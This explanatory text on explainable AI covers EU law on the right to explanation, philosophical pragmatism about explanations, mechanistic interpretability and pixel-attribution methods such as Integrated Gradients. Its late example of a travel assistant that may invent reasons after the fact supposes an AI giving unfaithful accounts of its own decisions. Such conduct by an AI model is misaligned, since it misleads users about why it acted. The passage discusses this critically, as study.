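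Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to know that an automated decision took place, to learn its significance and likely consequences, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this wording creates a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does.

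A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When CK asked for the reasoning, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

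An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency owed CK. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

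The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the agency had used, however complicated the calculation was. The agency also had to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

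The judges reached this standard partly by comparing translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR refer to useful information, the Romanian version to relevant information and the Spanish version to significant information, while the English and German words can also imply that the information is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also considered the purpose of the information. People cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so the explanation has to be good enough to let them contest the decision.

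The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires explanations to be faithful, and the requirement to be concise rules out those that are faithful but unreadable. The ruling does not prescribe a method for achieving both, but it suggests that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company can usually work this out, even for a neural network, by changing the inputs and running the network again. Stating the "principles" that a large network applies is much harder, since even its developers may not know them.

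The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would expose a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides, case by case, how much the customer may see. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. CK needs a short explanation of the refusal that she can understand, but the authority may need the whole formula to check whether that explanation is true.

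### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates the explanation owed to an organisation that uses a "high-risk" system from the explanation owed to people affected by the system's decisions. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The second is AI that is, or is part of, a product regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

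Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it (the deployer) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Much of this would belong in an institutional explanation.

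Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person subject to a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

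Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, such as when an employee looks at a score and then rejects an applicant. Its wording also focuses on the decision as a whole, with the model as one part of it. Suppose an employer receives 200 applications, a program ranks them, and staff read only the first 30. An applicant ranked 180th would need to know about the cut-off to understand the rejection. A list of the features that lowered the applicant's score could be perfectly faithful to the model and still omit the cut-off.

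| Provision | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data, to the person the data describe | The logic, significance and likely consequences of a fully automated decision | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to deployer | How to interpret and use the system, including its accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
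| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, for most Annex III systems, but older systems may be exempt |

Article 13 was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment the EU published in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and official guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

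Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. On paper, deployers must therefore start giving explanations sixteen months before providers must start supplying the information needed to write them.

Few people may be able to use Article 86 yet. The European Union also amended Article 111, which now exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would mean that a bank using an existing credit-scoring system doesn't have to explain anything under Article 86. But the amendment's preamble discusses the exemption mainly as relief for providers, so it could be read more narrowly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless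 of the exemption.

Most of these provisions do not cover the patient with the chest X-ray. A program that reads X-rays is normally a medical device, which makes it high-risk under Annex I, and Article 86 covers only systems under Annex III. The GDPR right concerns decisions that a computer makes alone, but a radiologist makes this diagnosis. From August 2028, the hospital, as deployer, will be entitled to information about the program, although the European Commission may limit this entitlement where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. The patient can still ask the doctor, and medical law may require the doctor to answer.

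An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, predicts that Article 86 will have a limited effect even when it applies, because it is confined to high-risk systems and overshadowed by the GDPR right. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, is more hopeful in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants official guidelines under which explanations would help people notice that a company has broken the law, for example by failing to supervise the system, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse one. The wording of Article 86 does not clearly support all of this, since "the main elements of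 the decision" need not include the company's own failures.

### Six kinds of explanation in British guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, went into more detail about content in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, published in 2020. Their guidance for organisations describes six types of explanation:

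- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language.
- A responsibility explanation names the people who developed and manage the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- A data explanation covers which data went into the decision and how the organisation used them.
- A fairness explanation describes the steps taken to avoid bias and whether the person received equitable treatment.
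- A safety and performance explanation describes what the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- An impact explanation describes how the organisation considered and monitored the system's effects on the person and on society.

The guidance lets organisations decide which types of explanation to put first, depending on factors such as the setting, the audience, the urgency and the possible effect on the person. It also distinguishes explaining the outcome of one decision from explaining how the organisation designed and ran the system.

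Most explanation methods from machine learning can contribute mainly to the rationale explanation, and perhaps to the data explanation. A heatmap, for example, might form part of a rationale for the radiologist. The hospital can answer the patient's and the regulator's questions without looking inside the network. The patient who wants to know who can check the diagnosis is asking for a responsibility explanation, which the hospital can give with a name and a telephone number. The regulator who asks which patients the program fails needs fairness and performance explanations, which the hospital can give only by testing the program on many patients.

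The guidance is advice and does not create a separate right to each type of explanation. An organisation could follow it conscientiously and still emphasise whatever makes it look best.

### When the explainer has something to protect

An engineer debugging a model and the colleague who explains it both want the explanation to be correct. But a lender may want a refused borrower to accept the decision, while the borrower may want grounds for overturning it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) calls such situations adversarial and argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for them.

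The argument depends on there being no single correct explanation that the lender could be required to give. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants one point for each €1,000 of income, adds 5 points for each year in their current job, and subtracts 20 points if they live in certain districts. It approves loans for applicants with 60 points or more. An applicant in one of those districts who earns €50,000 and has been in the same job for two years scores 50 + 10 − 20 = 40 and is refused.

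The lender can truthfully say that any one of three changes would have led to approval: an income of €70,000, four more years in the job, or a different address. The first two sound reasonable, but the third might reveal unlawful discrimination if most people in the districts that count against applicants belong to one ethnic group. If the lender reports only the income, its counterfactual explanation is correct, but the applicant has no reason to suspect that the address mattered.

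This model has three inputs and a formula that fits on one line. Real models may have hundreds of inputs, and different attribution methods can rank them differently, so a lender has many more explanations to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that this freedom lets a lender produce explanations nobody can contest, even without designing its model to fool a particular explanation method. Explanations are also limited to the model's inputs. If those don't include why someone missed a payment, no explanation of the output can mention that the person was in hospital, though this might be the best argument against the refusal.

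The same freedom makes trust a doubtful goal when explaining a decision to the person it went against. If the lender judged its explanations by whether applicants trusted it more afterwards, or by how few complained, the explanation about income would do better than the one about the address. However, an applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs the explanation about the address.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling offers applicants some protection. An account that mentions only income would arguably fail to tell the applicant which personal data the lender had used. The lender also cannot use trade secrecy to keep the formula from a regulator or court, and officials who had the formula would see the 20-point deduction at once. If the lender used a neural network, officials would need access to the network itself, so that they could change only the address on many applications and see how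 often the decision changed.

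## Does a good explanation depend on who is asking and why?

A lender can truthfully explain the same loan refusal by citing the applicant's income or the applicant's address. Which explanation is better seems to depend on what the applicant needs it for. Pragmatists about explanation hold that this is true in general, so nobody can rank explanations without first specifying an audience and a purpose. Their critics fear that this lets people pick whatever explanation suits them, whether or not it is true.

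### Explaining as an act of communication

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, develop this kind of view for medical AI, starting from an observation about science. Biologists can explain why a cheetah reaches 120 kilometres an hour by describing its muscles and metabolism, the fast prey it hunts, or the species it descended from. All three explanations are correct, and the best one depends on who is asking and why.

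Nyrup and Robinson account for this by treating explaining as something people do with words, like promising or warning. An explainer gives an audience information so that they will understand something, and the explanation is good if it would produce that understanding in people who paid attention and made an effort. People can also use explanations to mislead, but Nyrup and Robinson compare this to lying, which works only because listeners normally expect to hear the truth.

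They take understanding to be the ability to draw inferences. Someone could memorise a textbook's facts about computers, including that overheating breaks components, and still be unable to work out why a computer has stopped or how to prevent it from happening again. We would hesitate to say this person understands computers. Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because his purpose is now to repair it.

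These two ideas lead to a definition with five parts: an explainer S, an audience A, a phenomenon P (such as a model or one of its predictions), a conversation C about whether P is explainable, and the purposes that matter in C. P is explainable by S to A to the extent that S can give A information that enables A to draw the inferences about P needed for those purposes. S can be a person, a person using an explanation method, or a program that generates explanations by itself. Under this definition, the claim that a model is "explainable" is incomplete unless it names an audience and a purpose.

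The people debating whether the model is explainable set the purposes, and they may be neither the explainer nor the audience. Mo is right that Jill understands the fridge if she can repair it, even if she doesn't want to. Tomsett's roles and Zednik's questions, by contrast, start from the audience's interests. Suppose a regulator thinks patients should be able to challenge a program's diagnosis, while a hospital thinks they only need to follow their treatment. The regulator and the hospital could disagree about whether the program is explainable to patients. A survey of what patients want wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what patients *should* be able to do. Nyrup and Robinson want people to notice such disputes and argue about them openly, but don't claim to settle them.

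One recommended way to check a claim that a model is explainable is to start with who the audience is and what they need to achieve, then work backwards to the inferences this takes, the information those inferences require, and who will supply that information.

### A simple rule that explains nothing

An audience may be unable to draw the inferences it needs because the explainer keeps information secret, the technical vocabulary is unfamiliar, or the model is too complex to reason about in the time available. But an explanation can fail even when the model is simple and completely open, as Nyrup and Robinson show with an imaginary program that predicts traffic jams.

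The program uses traffic camera images to predict congestion at a junction called J58. Its engineers extract the rule it follows, which is that the more activity there is in a certain set of pixels, the more likely congestion is. Whether this rule explains anything depends on what the pixels show.

- If the pixels are scattered across several cameras in no recognisable pattern, the rule is short, faithful and easy to apply, but nobody can connect it with anything they know about roads.
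- If the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road that leads to J58, the engineers can infer that the program is monitoring cars on their way to the junction. They can also ask whether it will stay reliable when roadworks divert that traffic.
- If the pixels show a car park in another part of the city, everyone recognises the car park, but nobody knows why activity there should come before a jam at J58. The engineers can't tell when the rule will stop working.

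Scattered pixels lack what Nyrup and Robinson call a semantic mapping, a link between parts of the model and things people have concepts for. In the car park case, the engineers have such a mapping but lack domain knowledge, because they don't know how traffic in one place affects traffic in another. Even a perfectly accurate list of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction can leave its reader with either problem.

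### One model, three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson's main case is a real model whose developers described it as having good interpretability. It predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. The developers fitted it to data from a military hospital in Beijing, and it is only a weighted sum of nine measurements:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

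Some of the measurements are clinical, such as the patient's age, the cause of the injury and how long the condition has lasted. The others come from a brain scan and describe activity in particular areas, or how closely activity in one area follows activity in another. The model predicts the patient's score on a 23-point scale of signs of consciousness and whether the patient will recover. It was right 88 per cent of the time on patients outside the training data, including some from a hospital in Guangzhou.

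These predictions can affect a family's decision to withdraw life support. Eight of the patients regained consciousness after doctors had scored them below 7, the legal threshold for that decision. The model had correctly predicted recovery for seven of them.

The formula is short, and neuroscientists already have concepts for all nine measurements. The developers also estimated how much each mattered and related some of them to earlier studies. Nyrup and Robinson considered whether this made the model explainable for three purposes.

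To use the model for further research, neuroscientists need to compare its correlations with earlier findings and work out what they imply about the brain. The short formula and familiar measurements make this fairly easy, so the model is highly explainable for this purpose. Nyrup and Robinson add that a closer fit with existing knowledge does not always help research. Scientists often use machine learning to find new correlations, and they would miss discoveries if they accepted only what they could already make sense of.

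**Deciding whether to use the model elsewhere.** Suppose a physician has to decide, without testing the model on local patients, whether a new hospital should adopt it. The hospital's patients differ from those in Beijing and Guangzhou in age, income or genetics. One of the model's most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a group of connected brain areas. Researchers have linked this activity to factors including childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and meditation experience, but nobody knows whether these factors affect the model's predictions. If they do, and if they are more common at the new hospital, the model could fail there. It could also fail for one group of patients while its overall accuracy stayed the same. The physician can read every weight in the formula and list some of the risks, but still not know whether to rely on the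 model.

**Treating a patient.** A doctor has to combine the model's score with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is associated with recovery. One patient has a predicted score of 18 but tests negative for the enzyme, and another has a score of 13 and tests positive. The doctor can't tell from the nine weights which patient should have priority for treatment, because that depends on how much the blood test adds to what the model has already measured.

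For example, suppose a patient starts with an even chance of recovery. A positive prediction from the model is four times as common among patients who recover as among those who don't, and a positive blood test is three times as common. If the two results are independent among patients with the same outcome, two positives multiply the odds of recovery by 4 × 3 = 12, which raises the chance to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. But if the blood test is only a less precise indicator of what the model has already detected, it adds nothing, and the chance stays at the 4/5, or 80 per cent, from the model's prediction alone.

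Doctors could measure how much the model overlaps with one test, but not with every combination of tests they might order. Knowing the biology would help them judge which results are likely to overlap. They would also need practice, and Nyrup and Robinson point to Duke's sepsis tool, where specially trained nurses translated the tool's output into actions for other staff.

The formula is the same in all three cases, so a model's transparency can't by itself determine how explainable it is for a given purpose. One could object that the physician is missing facts about the brain, and that the model itself needs no further explanation. Nyrup and Robinson partly allow for this, since their definition identifies what an audience needs to know and they don't claim that all of it would count as an explanation *of* the model. But the definition makes "explainable" an unusually broad term. A new discovery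 about the brain could make an old model more explainable, even if no one had looked at the model again.

### Could astrology be a good explanation?

If the purpose decides whether an explanation is good, a strange enough purpose might make almost anything a good explanation. The philosophers Kitcher and Salmon raised this objection in 1987 against an earlier pragmatic theory, and Nyrup and Robinson adapt one of their examples. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose they believe in astrology, and the conversation's only relevant purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. An account of how the stars influenced the patient would then be a good explanation, even though the model had no information about the stars.

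Nyrup and Robinson accept this conclusion but think it is less radical than it sounds. Coherence is rarely the only purpose, since doctors and relatives normally want the story to be at least partly true, and astrology fails as soon as truth matters. They compare "good explanation" with the word "big". Whether eighteen centimetres is big depends on whether we are describing an insect or a person, but once we know which, we can't choose the answer.

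Nyrup and Robinson also argue that pragmatists can criticise the astrological explanation more effectively than people who say it fails to meet a definition. A pragmatist can say that giving relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and possibly manipulative, and that medical ethics requires doctors to tell the truth. This criticism makes it clear that the disagreement is about ethics. Nyrup and Robinson leave room for the view that a meaningful story could matter more than an accurate one for some dying patients.

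On this reply, an explanation has to be true only if its purpose requires it. That may be enough in the bedside case, where everyone can agree that the doctor acted badly, whether they call the story a bad explanation or a good explanation for a bad purpose. It is riskier when an organisation can choose the purpose to suit its own interests. A company that had promised explainable decisions might decide that its explanations were for reassuring customers, and false explanations that reassured them would then count as good. The Court of Justice prevented this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by setting the purpose itself. Explanations had to help people contest decisions, which a false account would not do.

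### From tailoring to persuasion

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. Even designers who want to tell the truth can end up with persuasive explanations if they fit them too closely to their audience. How well an explanation works for people may be linked to how they think and what they prefer. If so, researchers who keep improving explanations by that measure may build people's cognitive biases into them and make the model less transparent.

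Suppose developers repeatedly show radiologists heatmaps of chest X-rays from two methods and keep the method the radiologists prefer. Radiologists expect to see the lungs highlighted, so the developers could, without meaning to deceive anyone, end up with a method that highlights the lungs even when the network is responding to a hospital's label in the corner of the image.

Herman proposes research to separate explanations from the psychology of the people who judge them, so that designers can control how much accuracy they give up to make an explanation easier to follow. Nyrup and Robinson's definition also offers some protection, because it refers to what people can infer, not what they like. If the purpose is to find out what the network responds to, the radiologists' favourite heatmaps are bad explanations because they lead to false conclusions. But someone has to test what radiologists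 conclude from the heatmaps, which is harder than asking which ones they prefer.

### Which truths to tell, and what is true

People often confuse the claim that an explanation's audience determines which truths about a model are worth telling with the claim that the audience determines what is true of the model.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts something like the first claim and rejects a radical dependence on context that comes close to the second. Context can harmlessly settle which question someone is asking. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean "Why Adam and not someone else?", and the answer could be that nobody else was there. It might also mean "Why the apple and not the pie?", and the answer could be that Adam is watching his diet. Similarly, a borrower who was refused a loan might want to know which small changes would have led to approval,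 or why the bank uses this model and not another.

But once the question is clear, the audience can't choose the answer. Which small changes would have led to approval depends on the model's boundary between approval and refusal. Räz also warns that a narrow question can exclude what needs explaining. If the borrower asks only what she should change about her application, she won't learn from the answer that the bank should have used a different model.

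The brain-injury case supports the first claim but not the second. Researchers, hospital managers and doctors need different information, but the model's weights are the same for all of them. Nyrup and Robinson's definition does not require the second claim. They don't suggest in the astrology example that the stars influenced the prediction, only that a falsehood might serve some purposes.

A pragmatic theory can also be precise. *Toward a formal pragmatics of explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives a mathematical account of causal explanation based on how people converse. It builds on the idea that explanations answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" The model determines the answers to these questions, though the conversation can determine which of them is worth answering.

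Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) go further, suggesting that explanations may emerge when the model, its interpreters, the data, the tools and the social setting come together, rather than already exist inside the model. This is plausible if "explanation" means what people come to understand. It would be much harder to accept as a claim about what the model computes, because two people who change the same input in the same way and rerun the same network will get the same result, whatever their interests.

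However, truth can't be the only requirement, since a usable explanation has to leave out nearly everything. Räz adds that it usually has to distort some of what remains. A layperson's version may mislead if it doesn't mention how it differs from the full explanation, but mentioning every difference would make it too long again. Räz suggests giving people a simplified version and access to an expert who can fill the gaps that matter to them, but this takes much more work than giving everyone the same summary.

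Pragmatism suggests that a simplification is acceptable if it answers the person's question without leading her to a false conclusion. If a borrower wants to know whether a pay rise would help, telling her that income raises the score is incomplete but harmless. If she were told that only income matters, she would wrongly conclude that her address has no effect.

### Does a network have one true explanation?

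Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal parts to work out the algorithm it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these explanations should describe real causal processes in the network, whoever is asking. They say an explanation must be about the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to things that exist, trace the causes step by step without gaps, and be open to disproof. The claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it gives causal steps, but it fails as an explanation because the aether does not exist.

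They also define a stricter kind of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be what they call explanatorily faithful, the values sᵢ it predicts at each layer i must also be close to the network's real values xᵢ, for all the data in question. For example, two people can add the same three numbers in different orders and get the same total. A description of the first person's working would be behaviourally faithful to the second person, but not explanatorily faithful.

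This definition doesn't mention an audience, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't reject pragmatism altogether. They agree that the best choice among true explanations depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do, though neither affects whether an explanation is true. For example, someone who wants to steer a model roughly can manage with a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

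They also argue that each network has a single underlying explanation, which researchers can approximate. Philosophers use a similar argument to defend belief in things nobody can see, such as electrons. They say it would take a miracle for a theory to predict so much so well if it were far from the truth. In the same way, if an explanation correctly predicts the activity in every layer of a network and the effects of interfering with the network, it is probably close to the real one.

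Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria pick out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search very thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed a function called XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute XOR:

| Input a | Input b | a or b | a and b | a but not b | b but not a | XOR |
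|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", and gives 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and gives 1 when either is true. Both give the same output for every input, so a researcher would have to look inside a network to find out which one it uses.

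Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network, called circuits, that could each compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out each step. To check a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching them to the network.

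The problem grew with network size. When each hidden layer went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the improvement levelled off after four functions.

These results weaken the argument from miracles, at least for the tests that Méloux and colleagues used, because an explanation's success on a test is unsurprising when tens of thousands of rival explanations also pass it. Pragmatists can also draw on these results. As Méloux and colleagues note, researchers could stop expecting a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the network.

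But Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose the same throughout, so the rival explanations did not come from different audiences. The explanations also had to pass exact tests, which many other candidates would fail. When two explanations pass the same test, the test may be too weak to separate them, so passing it doesn't show that both are true or that people may choose whichever they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that a circuit that works by itself may not be what produces the output when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would have to account for everything in the network and justify whatever it left out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

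Nobody can search a large model this thoroughly, so it is unclear how far the problem extends. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the related assumption that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without concluding that only one of them is real. Researchers who want to control a model's outputs may likewise need to divide it differently from those who want to detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene. This pluralism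 is less troubling than the XOR results, because accounts of a cell and of its molecules can both be true, whereas the XOR explanations compete to describe the same thing at the same level.

### Is explanation the right remedy?

Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge that some philosophers doubt "explainable AI" is a useful term. People ask for explanations because they want to prevent failures, detect discrimination or decide what to rely on, and there may be more direct ways to do each. A bank can look for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions across groups of applicants. A hospital can check whether a model works on its patients by testing it on their past records. If such checks are enough, it may not matter that nobody can explain the model.

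The brain-injury case somewhat supports this argument. Nyrup and Robinson could make the physician's decision depend on an explanation only by assuming that she could not first test the model at the new hospital. In practice, testing would often be the better choice. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana and found that it did worse there.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues from pragmatist assumptions that opacity in medical models is a problem only if it interferes with two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the patients it was trained on, and getting the best decisions from clinicians and machines together. Post-hoc explanation is then only one possible remedy, alongside reliabilism, which bases trust on evidence that a model performs well, and models that are interpretable by design.

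Nyrup and Robinson can accept much of this, since they already say that the best response to a lack of explainability may be to simplify the system or train its users. But performance tests can't replace explanations for every purpose. They reveal failures only in the groups and conditions that somebody thought to test. They also do little to help a doctor judge whether a particular patient is an exception, and they would not help the neuroscientists, who want to understand the brain.

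### Explanation as interaction

The 2022 version of explanatory pragmatism described explanation as passing information from an explainer to an audience. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) instead describe it as an interaction, drawing on Activity Theory, which studies what people do in terms of their goals, tools and setting. They apply this framework to feature attribution, interface design and school lessons about AI. They still count faithfulness as part of what makes an explanation good, but argue that the explanation must also suit the participants' goals, tools and circumstances.

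The revision accounts for cases where people need practice more than information, such as doctors learning how much weight to give a model's score. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) similarly revises the idea of understanding, arguing that it requires skills people are responsible for having, not just abilities.

An interaction can also reveal why an explanation has failed. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, describe an imaginary student, Kimi, who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, a tutoring program gives her the same correct explanation. Kimi's arithmetic is fine, but she misreads which term to isolate first. A human tutor would notice the pattern and ask her what she thought had gone wrong. By the 2022 definition, the program's explanation already fails, because Kimi still can't draw the inference she needs.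 The conversation also lets the tutor find out what to say instead.

But conversation can also make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. In another of Mathur and Desai's examples, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant says it chose somewhere with family-friendly parks because he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether these facts influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant came up with the reasons afterwards. Asking more questions may only get him more reasons of the same kind. To find out whether mentioning the child made a difference, he could start several new conversations, mention the child in only some of them, and compare the recommendations.

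## What does a heatmap compute?

A heatmap is a list of numbers, one for each pixel or region of an image, displayed as colours. The common methods all begin with a network's score for one class, such as CheXNet's score for pneumonia. Call this score f(x), where x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d) lists the brightness of the image's d pixels. A method gives each pixel i a number φᵢ for its importance. There are many methods because people can mean different things by how much a pixel mattered.

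### Changing a pixel slightly

The simplest answer is the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient at pixel i is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay the same. If the gradient is 0.2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives them for every pixel. Many maps show only the gradient's size, so a pixel where brightening would raise the score looks the same as one where it would lower the score.

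A pixel can contribute a lot to a network's score and still have a small gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the score has almost stopped rising, which is called saturation. When a network's score for pneumonia is near its maximum, the pixels that raised it may have gradients close to zero.

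Another method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a weighted sum, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each input's exact contribution. If a lender's model awards one point for each €1,000 of income, the gradient is 1 point per €1,000, and an applicant with €50,000 gets 50 points from income. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one input to another, so the product is only an approximation, and saturation still affects it. A black pixel always scores 0 because its value is 0.

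Gradients can also differ sharply between two almost identical images, which makes the maps look speckled. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes a remedy called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to perhaps 50 copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages the maps.

### Covering part of the image

Occlusion measures a larger change. Software covers one patch of the image, often with a grey square, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

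φₚ = f(x) − f(x with patch p covered)

Occlusion covers one square patch of the image, measures how far the class score falls, then moves the square and repeats. It doesn't require access to the inside of the network, but it takes many runs. Covering a 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel squares, side by side, takes 196. A negative result means the score rose when the patch was covered, so the patch had been counting against the class.

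### Measuring from a baseline

Some methods compare the whole image with a baseline, a reference input x′ that is supposed to represent the absence of anything to see. For images it is often all black. The pixel scores can then divide up the difference between the two predictions:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. If the model gives an X-ray a score of 0.8 and the baseline a score of 0.1, the pixel scores add up to 0.7. The gradient lacks this property, so its values can't be read as shares of the prediction.

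Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed a complete method called Integrated Gradients. They could think of no experimental test that would separate a bad explanation method from a badly behaved network, so they started from properties that any method should have. For example, if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and gets a different prediction, that feature's attribution should not be zero. The gradient fails this requirement when the network's output is saturated.

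Integrated Gradients blends the baseline into the real image in small steps, so that a black picture gradually brightens into the X-ray. It computes the gradients at every step, averages them for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position on the path from the baseline, where it is 0, to the real image, where it is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of its exact value. The scores are complete because, at each small step, the change in the network's prediction is the sum of every pixel's gradient times its change in brightness. Adding up these changes gives the whole difference between the predictions for the baseline and the real image.

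Two networks that give the same output for every possible input always get the same Integrated Gradients, however they compute that output. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this property so that irrelevant details of a network's construction would not change the explanation users get. But it also means the method cannot show which of several equivalent algorithms a network uses.

### Averaging over every order

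Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. To apply them to an image, start with the baseline and switch its features to their real values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score when its turn comes. Since the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

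S is any set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the network's score when only the features in S are present. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. These scores are complete too.

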